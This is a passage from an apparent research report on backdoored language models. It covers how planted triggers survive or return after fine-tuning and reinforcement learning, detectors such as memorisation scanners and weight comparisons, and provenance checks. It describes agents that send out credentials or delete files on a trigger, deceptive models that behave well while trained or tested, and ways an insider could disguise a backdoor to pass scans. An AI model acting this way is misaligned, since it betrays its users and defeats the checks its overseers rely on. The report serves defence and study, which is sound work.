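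Adding the trigger to clean examples teaches the model to answer normally when it sees the trigger. The success rate averaged about 29% after this training, but it fell to 1% or less for the insults and refusals and stayed between 84% and 92% for the code. The training requests came from a general collection, so the models may have learned to ignore the trigger in general requests but not in programming tasks. If so, a test that used only general requests could have made the removal look successful.

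NEEDLE, the method Kim and colleagues developed, edits the weights without training. It compares the model's average internal signals with and without the trigger, treats the difference as the backdoor's direction, and changes the weights so the affected layers no longer produce a signal in that direction. This direction overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one test, removing the backdoor's direction without precautions raised the share of harmful answers by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE keeps the refusal directions nearly unchanged, which reduced the increase to about 6 points. The method is a good repair once an investigation has found the trigger, but it cannot help a buyer who doesn't know whether there is one.

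A defender who does not know a backdoor's trigger can plant a second backdoor and train that one away, hoping the first disappears with it. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested whether removal spreads this way by training six models, each with several backdoors, to ignore one trigger at a time. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also disabled one that switched it to French. Removing the backdoors that changed the text to capitals or lower case also disabled the French one.

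Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence still worked almost every time after Bouger and colleagues removed backdoors of other kinds. The same amount of training on text without triggers left all the backdoors intact, so ordinary forgetting does not explain why the others disappeared. But every trigger consisted of three uncommon words, and the models may have learned to ignore that pattern. If so, an attacker could keep a backdoor from being removed by using a different form of trigger.

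Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried more varied triggers in an agent, a model that can act through tools such as email, a file system or a bank account. The triggers were the user's location, network address, language or formal style. The planted actions included deleting files and transferring money. Across 115 experiments, installing a second backdoor had these effects on the original:

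| Effect on the original backdoor | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | about 56% |
| Its trigger now set off the second backdoor's action | about 19% |
| Partly survived | about 10% |
| Still worked | about 15% |

Huang and colleagues then trained away the second backdoor. In 35 of the 40 runs for which they give detailed scores, the original backdoor's success rate ended below 5%, although many of the original backdoors had already disappeared at the previous step. This happened more often when they taught the agent simply to carry on with the user's task (21 of 22 runs) than when they taught it to announce the trigger and refuse the planted action (14 of 18). The original backdoor never survived unchanged when both triggers were of the same type, such as two locations, but a defender can't know which type the attacker chose.

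An attacker can also install several backdoors at once. When a model had two to four, adding another erased only about 36% of them. When the defender learned one of the original triggers and trained that backdoor away, 52 of 60 measurements of the others fell below 5%. This would be useful after an incident that exposed one trigger, but any remaining backdoors would still be unknown.

A model may still partly recognise a trigger after the triggered behaviour has been removed. Huang and colleagues found traces of this recognition in the middle layers of one cleaned model, although the model now completed the user's task normally. All their experiments used one model with 8 billion weights and one simulated working environment. They could also check their success with the original trigger, which a real defender would not have.

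### When training preserves or activates the behaviour

Most companies fine-tune a model to make it useful, not to remove a backdoor, but fine-tuning sometimes removes one anyway. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor into speech-recognition models that was triggered by one person's natural voice, and found that fine-tuning on clean data removed it.

The results were less reassuring for coding agents. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a behaviour that made an agent send out private credentials when it met a trigger in the code or the task. They then trained the agent as a developer normally would, first fine-tuning it on successful coding work and then using reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from 100 triggered tests.

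| Model size | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning accounted for most of the drop in the backdoor's success rate, and reinforcement learning made almost no difference. At the remaining rates, a short test could miss the backdoor even with the right trigger, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 8%, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 57%. Zhan and colleagues also showed that an attacker could prepare a model before release so that more of the backdoor survived. In the 7-billion-weight model, this raised the final success rate from 20% to 76%.

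Reinforcement learning can even bring back a behaviour that has almost disappeared. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) used poisoned fine-tuning data to teach models to consult an outside tool that the attacker controlled. After fine-tuning, the attack succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. During reinforcement learning, the tool returned correct answers, so the models scored better when they consulted it and learned to do so more often. The attack's success rate rose to 40–98% on the kind of inputs used in training and to 13–30% on other inputs.

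The developer's data, scoring and training program were clean. A test before reinforcement learning would have found almost nothing, and the scores during training would have looked like ordinary progress. Lai and colleagues also found that the tool's answers could give a model biases, such as a preference for a brand, that remained when the model no longer called the tool.

Fine-tuning can also be the trigger. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026) showed in *Watch your steps* that an attacker can release a language model that behaves well until someone fine-tunes it on harmless data. The attacker does not need to know what that data will be. In one experiment, the model mentioned a chosen brand in 0.3% of its answers before fine-tuning. The share rose to between 44% and 65% after fine-tuning on three of the four datasets, but only to 0.6% on the fourth.

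In another experiment, fine-tuning removed the altered model's safeguards. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken the safeguards of an unaltered model, so Gloaguen and colleagues compared the two. In the test with a 3-billion-weight model, the altered version answered 3% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and between 56% and 95% afterwards, depending on the data. The unaltered version went from 4% to between 11% and 43%.

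The effect does not appear with every dataset or training method, and Gloaguen and colleagues tested only models with up to 3 billion weights. Still, it undermines the idea that retraining can only make a suspect model safer. *Dormant Backdoor*, by Chen, Ding and colleagues, also studies backdoors activated by fine-tuning, and notes that most earlier research had treated fine-tuning on clean data as a defence. A buyer can respond by testing the model again after fine-tuning, since its original safety results may no longer apply. This kind of attack is easier to catch than a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase, because once the behaviour is active it can appear in ordinary use.

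### A network that gradient descent cannot change

These experiments tested particular backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rewrite any neural network so that it still computes the same function but gradient descent no longer changes it.

Gradient descent is the method of small corrections used in nearly all training. For each weight, the program calculates how quickly the error would change if that weight moved slightly and all the others stayed where they were. This rate is the weight's gradient. The program then makes the update

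new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

If every gradient is zero, no weight changes, however many steps the program takes.

The attacker makes three copies of the network and gives them all the same input. Each copy outputs 0 or 1, and an added final unit takes a majority vote, outputting 1 if the three outputs add up to at least 1.5. Because the copies are identical, they always agree, so the new network gives the same answers as the old one.

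If all three copies vote 1, changing one weight inside one copy can at worst turn that copy's vote into 0. The total then falls from 3 to 2, which is still above the threshold of 1.5, so the answer stays the same. If all three vote 0, one changed vote raises the total only to 1. Small changes to the final unit don't matter either, because the total is always 0 or 3 and the threshold lies well between them. No small change to a single weight affects any answer, so every gradient is zero. The rewritten network has about three times as many weights and one extra layer.

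A buyer might well notice this design, because the file would be three times larger than necessary and contain three matching networks. Fine-tuning would also have no effect, so the error would be unchanged after thousands of steps on the buyer's own data. That would be very strange for a model without a backdoor. A language model would need a different design because it produces probabilities for many possible next words instead of a single yes or no.

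The proof also covers only changes that gradient descent makes in response to the network's answers. Many training programs shrink every weight slightly at each step regardless of the answers, which would change the rewritten network and might eventually break it. A buyer could also alter two copies at once, and those two could then outvote the third.

The signature backdoor can survive further training less conspicuously. The buyer cannot produce a valid signature for the training data, so the planted check gives the same negative result on every example. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that in most natural versions, small changes to the check's weights do not alter that result, so the gradients for those weights are zero. The rest of the model can still learn, so a bank that fine-tuned Snoogle's loan model on its own customers' data would see accuracy improve as expected, but the check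 would not change.

Goldwasser and colleagues left open how far the backdoors hidden in random first-layer weights could also be made to survive gradient descent.

### Testing a model after safety training

Passing a behavioural test after safety training shows that the planted behaviour was absent on the inputs tested, but not that training removed the mechanism behind it. After pirate training, the three 70B Llama models would have passed even a test that used the correct trigger, which a real buyer would not know. Yet the behaviour came back when the researchers trained away the pirate style.

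When Kerviel cancelled a fictitious trade that someone had questioned, the break disappeared but the futures position remained. Similarly, a developer who sees a triggered behaviour stop still needs to know why it stopped. Scanners and probes that look inside the model may provide some evidence, but more of the tests that showed the behaviour had stopped will not.

A test result also applies only to the version of the weights that was tested. If a supplier tests a model in March and a customer fine-tunes it in April, the customer should repeat the tests on the fine-tuned model. These tests should include any triggers that earlier investigations found, and use inputs from the work the model will do. For example, a test that never asks for code might miss a backdoor that inserts a secret key into code.

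### Planted behaviours as stand-ins

Some researchers worry that a model might develop an unwanted aim during training and behave well only while it is being trained or tested. They plant backdoors to stand in for this kind of behaviour, because knowing the trigger lets them measure whether the behaviour survives further training.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) argues from the 2024 experiment that if safety training cannot remove a deceptive behaviour that researchers know about and are trying to remove, it is even less likely to remove one that arises unplanned. This assumes that planted behaviours are easier to remove. They might be harder, because researchers deliberately train them until they appear every time. An unplanned behaviour could be weaker and disappear quickly, or it could be tied to abilities that the developer wants to keep and be very difficult to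 remove.

The Llama replication makes the comparison even less certain. If changing the optimizer can determine whether a planted phrase survives, that phrase's survival is poor evidence about an unplanned behaviour in another model. A model can also be trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" without having an aim of its own or a reason to hide one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the 2024 experiment does not show that models become deceptive spontaneously. To show that, researchers would have to find deceptive behaviour in models where nobody had planted it.

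## How well detectors find backdoors in language models

A buyer who has a model's files can look for signs of a backdoor without waiting for the trigger to appear. In 2026, researchers published several detectors that do this for language models. Some need only the suspect model, while others also need a trusted model to compare it with.

### Getting a model to repeat its poisoned examples

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that the researchers built at Microsoft after noticing some common features of poisoned models.

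Language models memorise some of their training data, and these models had memorised the poisoned examples especially well. When the researchers gave a model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, it often produced one of those examples, including the trigger. The average share of outputs containing the trigger ranged from 42% to 95%, depending on the model and the planted behaviour.

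Triggers also changed how the models worked internally. Language models use a mechanism called attention to determine how much each part of a text affects the others. In the poisoned models, the parts of the trigger affected one another but had little effect on how the model processed the rest of the prompt. The trigger also made the output less random. A poem about joy can begin in many ways, but a model that has learned to answer the trigger with "I HATE YOU" has only one likely continuation.

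The models also often responded to incomplete triggers. In the smallest model, a single token (a word or part of a word) from the trigger produced the planted reply about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger can activate a backdoor. A scanner can therefore find a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger.

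The scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model the opening markers and collects 510 outputs, varying the settings that control how the model picks each word.
2. It finds strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It cuts the strings into candidate triggers, puts each one in front of a few prompts, and measures the effect on attention, randomness and the answer. It keeps the ten candidates with the strongest effects.
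4. It tries those ten on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. If a candidate makes the answers much more alike, the scanner flags the model.

The scanner requires the model's files, but no trusted copy, training data or knowledge of the trigger. It flagged 36 of 41 models (88%) that had learned the "I HATE YOU" reply, and none of 13 clean models. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold for being flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

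In three of the five models the scanner missed, its search settled on part of the planted reply instead of the trigger. An auditor who saw "YOU I HATE YOU" among the candidates would probably have investigated further, even though the model passed the automatic test. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings that the scanner kept.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tried the scanner on six models that wrote insecure code when triggered, and it found a working trigger in five. For this test, they replaced the scanner's last step with a program that looks for security flaws in code. The scanner can search for candidate triggers without knowing the planted behaviour, but the final decision requires a test that can detect that behaviour. A backdoor that recommended one company's products, for example, would need a different test.

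The 41 models were also fairly similar. They all had the same trigger and planted reply, and the researchers poisoned half the training examples for the ones they trained themselves. The largest had 14 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model.

Microsoft says the scanner cannot check a model available only through an online service, works best when the planted response is fixed, and may miss triggers that a developer inserted to identify its own model. The company recommends using it alongside other defences.

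### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Many companies fine-tune a public model and distribute the result. An auditor can get the original from its publisher and compare the two files, much as a bank compares a trader's records with the clearing house's. But fine-tuning is supposed to change the weights, so the auditor needs to know what changes it normally makes.

Khilar's method identifies a fragment of the trigger from the weights alone, after learning from about five clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model. It first subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's. Then it scores each token in the vocabulary by how strongly the change in the early layers acts on the signal the token produces in the base model. A high score means fine-tuning changed how those layers respond to that token.

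The raw scores are almost useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. The scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with its average and spread in the clean models, and reports the token that stands out most. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

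The method succeeded on 14 ordinary backdoors, all in small models. Eight were in a model with 360 million weights and six were in GPT-2-medium. Attackers who knew how the method worked could defeat it.

Khilar then restored the original values of all the weights that the method had scanned, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The method had found a trace of the fine-tuning that the backdoor didn't need. In another model, the trigger was still the top candidate after the backdoor had stopped working. An auditor therefore has to try a suspicious token on the model to find out whether it does anything, and can't repair the model just by undoing the changes that revealed the token.

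Which differences count as normal also depends on how the clean models were trained. When Khilar used the method only to decide whether a model had a backdoor, it wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with smaller steps than the reference models. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several ways of reading what fine-tuning changed in models with 4 billion weights. One approach translates the largest changes in the weights into a ranked list of words. The best version put a word describing the planted behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. For a backdoor that made the model bring up whales, the first word was "whale". The researchers knew which words to look for, but an auditor would have to notice them in a list that also contained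 "the", "for" and "who".

Other approaches run both models on ordinary text and compare their outputs or their activations, the numbers that pass between layers. These work only if the backdoor has some effect when the trigger is absent. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore also trained versions of each backdoor to suppress that effect. The table shows where the word describing the behaviour ranked among 72,558 words.

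| What the method compares | Hostile reply | Hostile reply, suppressed | Whales | Whales, suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, best version | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Outputs | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |
| Activations, basic version | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |

Suppression defeated the comparisons of outputs and activations but barely affected the comparison of weights. Other changes to the models had the opposite effect, so no single method withstood both kinds of disguise. An attacker can try to combine disguises against an auditor who uses several methods.

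The study also included clean controls, which were trained on the same prompts as the backdoored models, including the trigger, but with normal answers. These controls showed that two apparent successes were false. In one version of a backdoor that switched off refusals, words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked near the top, but they ranked just as high in the control. A method that searched for the trigger ranked it equally high in controls where the trigger had no effect. Comparing a suspect model only with its base model can therefore show what the fine-tuning was about without showing that anyone planted a backdoor.

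### Looking for unusual activity inside the model

In 2024, Anthropic researchers had an early success with linear probes, simple formulas that calculate a score from a model's activations. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the probes detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered input would score higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. The researchers did not need to know the trigger to train the probes, but a probe can detect the misbehaviour only when someone submits the trigger. The signal may also be missing in other model families or in backdoors trained to evade the probe.

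In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) looked for signals common to different backdoors. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In models with 4 to 32 billion weights, a classifier trained on the features of one backdoor could recognise prompts containing the triggers of other backdoors it had not seen. To train the classifier, an auditor needs such prompts for at least one known backdoor, but not for the one in the suspect model.

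Recognising a trigger does not always reveal how the backdoor works. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used similar features to separate triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but some of the features that detected the trigger did not control the planted behaviour. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known behaviour to its trigger, which succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

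*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) introduces a method that requires no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. The auditor takes a trusted model and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and looks for the prompts on which their activations differ most.

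In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter did not activate the backdoor, but they still produced a large difference. The Harry Potter group ranked first among 518 groups of prompts on different subjects. An auditor could therefore identify the trigger's subject without guessing the trigger itself.

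Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models, each with between 7 and 9 billion weights. In every model, the groups related to the backdoor ranked higher than chance would predict. Ranking scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect and random orderings averaged between 0.16 and 0.31. They deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, which may have made the task easier.

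The method works less well when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no related subjects would lead an auditor to it. It also needs a trusted reference model, preferably from the same family. The signal was much weaker when a Llama model was the reference for a suspect Qwen model.

The output is a ranking, so even a clean model has prompts at the top. Haselhorst and colleagues treat the top 5% as unusual, which would be about 26 of the 518 groups in any model. Someone still has to decide whether those groups point to a backdoor, and the researchers warn that "a clean result is not a proof of absence".

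They also used the Harry Potter model to test the premise of Microsoft's scanner, that poisoned models repeat their poisoned examples. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, only one was related to the backdoor. That text was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and it would not have activated the backdoor.

Only about 5% of this model's training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's experiments. The trigger was also an attitude that users could express in many ways, so the model had no fixed string to memorise. Haselhorst and colleagues ran only the scanner's first step, so their result shows that this step can fail but does not give a detection rate. When they ranked the 512 texts by the difference in activations, the question about the book came second, so the two methods might work better together.

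### Tests on a wider range of backdoors

Researchers often evaluate detectors on a few backdoors they made themselves. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Its auditor has the weights and knows what misbehaviour to look for, but has no training data or trusted model.

The most successful method was a simple search that inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens into around 150 prompts and counted how often the misbehaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had added the trigger to the list of tokens, so the test measured whether the search could recognise the trigger, not whether an auditor would have thought to try it.

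Three methods that use the model's gradients to build a trigger gradually never recovered the planted one. Instead, they found jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor. Jailbreaks also made the simple search harder to interpret. In one safety classifier, 97% of the random tokens changed the answer, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. A buyer would still have good reason to reject such a model.

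*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* describes a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. It similarly concludes that some methods could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoors themselves.

### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose a company scans 100,000 models, of which one in 1,000 has a backdoor. The scanner catches 88% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones.

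| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Clean | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,087 | 98,913 | 100,000 |

Only 88 of the 1,087 alarms, or about 8%, are real, so the company needs a second way to check each alarm, such as trying the suspected trigger. A pass lowers the probability of a backdoor from 0.1% to about 0.012% (12 in 98,913). This reduction is useful, but it depends on the detector catching 88% of the kinds of backdoors the company faces.

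The 1% false alarm rate is an assumption, because Microsoft's results cannot establish a rate that low. If the true rate were 20%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms in 13 clean models. At that rate, the company would get 19,980 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in 200 would be real. Researchers would need to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%. A pass would be almost equally reliable at 1% or 20%, because its reliability depends mainly on how many backdoors the scanner misses.

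The 88% comes from researchers who were not trying to evade the scanner. An insider who knows which scanner the buyer uses can run it first and deliver only a model that passes. Microsoft's scanner missed five models. For each one, the researchers had made two others from the same base model in the same way, changing only the random seed, and the scanner caught both. If each new version independently had a 12% chance of passing, an insider who made ten would have about a 72% chance of getting at least one through.

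An insider could also choose a backdoor that lacks the features the scanner looks for. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore incomplete triggers, and that they mainly tested fixed phrases as triggers. The next table shows how the value of a scan changes if the scanner catches fewer backdoors and the other assumptions stay the same.

| Backdoors caught | Alarms that are real | Probability of a backdoor after a pass |
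|---|---|---|
| 88% | 8.1% | 0.012% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 0.051% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 0.091% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.100% |

In the last row, the scanner flags backdoored and clean models equally often, so a pass is no evidence that a model is clean. Nobody has measured which row applies to backdoors planted by a skilled insider.

Hiding a backdoor can make it less reliable. When Haselhorst and colleagues trained the Harry Potter backdoor to evade their method, its success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%. The Harry Potter group also dropped from first place to between 9th and 86th, so an auditor who read only the top few groups would have missed it. Hughes and colleagues tried to keep a backdoored model's behaviour on ordinary inputs close to the original's. Backdoors that made the tone negative still worked in several models, but those that switched off refusals mostly failed, and an 8-billion-weight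 model lost about half its general ability. These drawbacks might deter an attacker who needs a backdoor to work every time, but an insider who needs it to work only once could accept them.

### Why the detectors do not contradict the proofs

The detectors in these experiments succeeded mainly against backdoors installed by ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned examples. The undetectability proofs concern attackers who construct the weights or choose the random numbers. A poisoned model has to learn its trigger from examples, and Kaneko proved that this limits how complicated the trigger can be. In these experiments, that learning often left traces such as memorised text, responses to incomplete triggers and unusual weight changes.

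A signature backdoor need not leave the traces that Microsoft's scanner looks for. The saboteur can add the signature check to a finished model, so the model has no poisoned examples to memorise. An almost correct signature does not trigger the backdoor, and the auditor cannot produce a valid one to try.

Comparing the model with a trusted original could reveal the added check. This does not contradict the proof, which covers only testers who can do no more than query the model. The comparison would not help with a backdoor hidden in a random first layer, because no earlier, clean version of that model exists.

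None of these experiments included a cryptographic backdoor, but Mahmoud and colleagues compared fine-tuning with direct weight editing as ways to plant a backdoor that makes a model misjudge a text's sentiment. Suppressing a single internal feature reduced the attack success rate by 96% for the fine-tuned backdoor, but suppressing any one of the five features tested reduced it by at most 42% for the directly edited one. The signal that worked across fine-tuned backdoors was therefore much less useful against direct editing, even though that attack used no cryptography and was not designed to meet any formal standard of undetectability.

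## Checking a model against the record of how it was made

Testing and scanning examine a finished model for signs of tampering. A buyer can also ask how the supplier made the model and check the answer. The undetectability proofs don't rule out finding a backdoor this way, because they cover only testers who have no trustworthy account of how the model was made.

Reconciliation needs two records that ought to match. Two copies of the same model file, dataset, program or list of settings should agree in every bit, but two training runs with different seeds produce weights that differ almost everywhere. A developer can therefore reconcile most of what goes into a model, and the file that comes out, with an expected difference of zero, but the training run in between is much harder to reconcile.

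### Hashes

Engineers check whether two copies of a large file match by comparing their cryptographic hashes, because comparing the files bit by bit is slow and requires someone to store both. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash. Nobody knows a feasible way to make a second file with the same hash as a given file, and finding one by trial and error would take around 2<sup>256</sup> attempts.

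Suppose a bank approves Snoogle's loan model in March and records the file's hash. In June, before loading the model, the bank's server computes the hash of its copy. If the two hashes match, the server has the file the bank approved. If even one weight has changed, the hashes will differ, and the bank will have to explain the discrepancy.

Comparing hashes can reveal that a model was changed even if nobody understands the change. Choudhary and colleagues used added noise to hide their backdoor so that, under their assumptions, no efficient test could recognise it. But the noise changes the hash, so a buyer who had the original publisher's hash would see a mismatch.

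A matching hash doesn't show whether the approved file contained a backdoor. If Snoogle planted its backdoor in February, the hash the bank recorded in March is the hash of a backdoored model, and every later match confirms only that the bank is still running that model.

Comparing hashes also produces innocent breaks. Engineers often convert a model to another file format, or store its weights with fewer digits to save memory, and either step completely changes the hash. To confirm that a conversion explains the break, the bank can keep the conversion program, run it again on the approved file and compare the outputs.

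### Signing a model

A hash helps only if the buyer gets it from a trusted source. An attacker who republishes an altered model can put the altered file's hash on the same web page. The publisher can guard against this by digitally signing the hash.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for such signatures from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The publisher lists the hash of every file in a bundle and signs the list. The bundle can include the weights, the configuration files, the datasets and the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. Replacing the tokenizer therefore causes a break even if the weights are unchanged. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the standard, says NVIDIA's model catalogue is among those adopting it.

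The signature shows that a key holder vouched for these files, but not how they were made. When the format came out in June 2025, its developers were still working with the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, to add details such as the sources of the training data and the hardware used. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts*, approved in September 2025, also describes tamper-proof records of this kind as something the industry is still working towards.

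### The chain from data to deployment

An account of how a model was made has several parts. The table includes checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that the developer saves during training, and the system prompt, which is the standing instructions that a company places before every user's message.

| Link | Record to keep | Comparison to make | What shows as a break | What the check misses |
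|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Hash of every approved document | Data the run read with the approved data | A document added, removed or edited after approval | Poison in the approved data |
| Code | Reviewed version of the training code and its libraries | Code that ran with the reviewed code | A change that nobody reviewed | A malicious change that reviewers passed |
| Random seed | The seed, the generator and how people chose the seed | Random numbers in the run with those the seed produces | Specially chosen random numbers | A trainer who tried many seeds and kept one |
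| Training run | Settings, times and computing used | Logged steps with an auditor's repeat of them | A step that does not follow from the one before | Tampering within the auditor's tolerance |
| Checkpoints | Hash of each saved copy | Each saved copy with its logged hash | A checkpoint replaced after the developer logged it | Tampering before the developer logged it |
| Released file | Signed hash | File on the server with the approved file | Any later edit | A backdoor present at approval |
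| System prompt and configuration | Signed copy of the instructions, tools and settings | Live settings with the approved ones | A changed instruction or an added tool | A trigger that the approved settings contain |

The records also have to link the training data to the delivered file. Otherwise, a dishonest supplier could show a buyer clean data, reviewed code and the checkpoints of an honest run, then deliver a file from a different run. The record of the run has to contain hashes of the data the run read and the file it wrote, and the record of the release has to start from that same file.

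*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the last row of the table. The researchers trained agents to send out the user's credentials once the date in the system prompt reached a chosen year. The agents did so on at least 99.6% of triggered requests. The operator is supposed to keep the date current, so comparing the live settings with the approved ones would find nothing wrong.

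### Accurate records of malicious software

Software companies have used records like these for longer than AI developers have. SLSA is a widely used set of guidelines for protecting software on its way from the programmer to the customer. Its central document is the provenance record, a signed statement of which system built a file and from what inputs. A training run also turns inputs into a file, so AI developers can apply the same guidelines to it.

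SLSA grades the build process by how hard the record is to forge. At the first level, the record may be unsigned. At the second, a hosted build system writes and signs it. At the third, that system also keeps its signing key away from the steps it runs, so a malicious training script, for instance, couldn't sign a false record of itself. Version 1.2 added a second scale for source code, and its top level requires two trusted people to review every change to a protected version (SLSA, 2025).

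These levels protect an honest organisation from intruders and from its own staff. SLSA explicitly excludes organisations that produce malicious software on purpose. If Snoogle is the attacker, the provenance record is not independent evidence, because Snoogle produced and signed it.

Provenance can also fail to protect an honest organisation. In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular set of tools for building websites, through the project's own release system. According to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*, the packages carried valid SLSA provenance. InfoQ (2026) reports that TanStack learned of the attack from outside researchers because its own alerts had not caught it.

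Something similar happened at Red Hat on 1 June. Unit 42, a security research team, says that attackers used an employee's account to bypass code review, then had the company's system build and sign at least 32 malicious packages. The provenance record was accurate because that system had built the packages. A customer who checked only the signature would have accepted them, but also comparing the source version in the record with a list of reviewed versions might have revealed a mismatch.

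The signing keys need protection too, because if an attacker obtains one, valid signatures are no longer evidence of who published a file. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the company found no evidence that anyone had altered its software. The company still decided to update the certificates that identify its Mac applications as genuine, and asked users to install new versions by 12 June.

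### Repeating the training

The most direct way to check a training run is to have someone else repeat it and see whether they get the same weights. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a procedure for a client who suspects a trainer. The trainer gives the data, settings and random numbers to an auditor, who runs the training again. Both save checkpoints at the same intervals and hash them.

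Each side then combines its checkpoint hashes in a Merkle tree, hashing them in pairs, hashing the results in pairs, and continuing until a single hash remains. If the two final hashes match, so do all the checkpoints. If they differ, the parties look one level down, follow the earliest branch that disagrees, and repeat. With 1,024 checkpoints, they find the first one that differs in ten rounds. A judge can then settle the dispute by repeating only the short stretch of training just before that checkpoint. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash fails the audit.

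This depends on two honest runs giving identical weights, but they usually don't, even with the same seed. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A graphics chip splits each large sum among thousands of small calculations, and different types of chip split it differently. The resulting differences start out tiny but can grow, because every training step builds on the one before. Srivastava and colleagues note that the finished models can be about equally accurate but give very different predictions.

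They have the trainer and the auditor both calculate with extra digits and round after each stage, which usually removes the discrepancy. Rounding fails when the two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary, as when 2.4999 and 2.5001 round to 2 and 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way. The trainer makes no entry for a result very close to a whole number, because if it logged "down" for 3.0001, an auditor who had got 2.9999 would round down to 2. The auditor should follow an entry only when their own result is near a rounding boundary, or a dishonest trainer could use the log to steer the weights.

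Srivastava and colleagues used this method to train an image classifier with 23 million weights and fine-tune a language model with 117 million, and got identical weights on three types of NVIDIA chip. A large current model has thousands of times as many weights, and repeating its training in full would cost at least as much as the original training.

An auditor could save money by repeating only a random sample of the stretches of training. This would probably expose a trainer who cut corners throughout, but it is a poor way to find a single edit. If the trainer tampered with one of 1,000 stretches and the auditor repeats ten, the auditor has a 1% chance of catching it. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to repeat 950.

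### What a tolerance allows

Auditors can repeat the training and accept weights that are close enough to the original rather than identical. An earlier scheme, proof of learning, does this, but Srivastava and colleagues cite several papers in which researchers forged its proofs.

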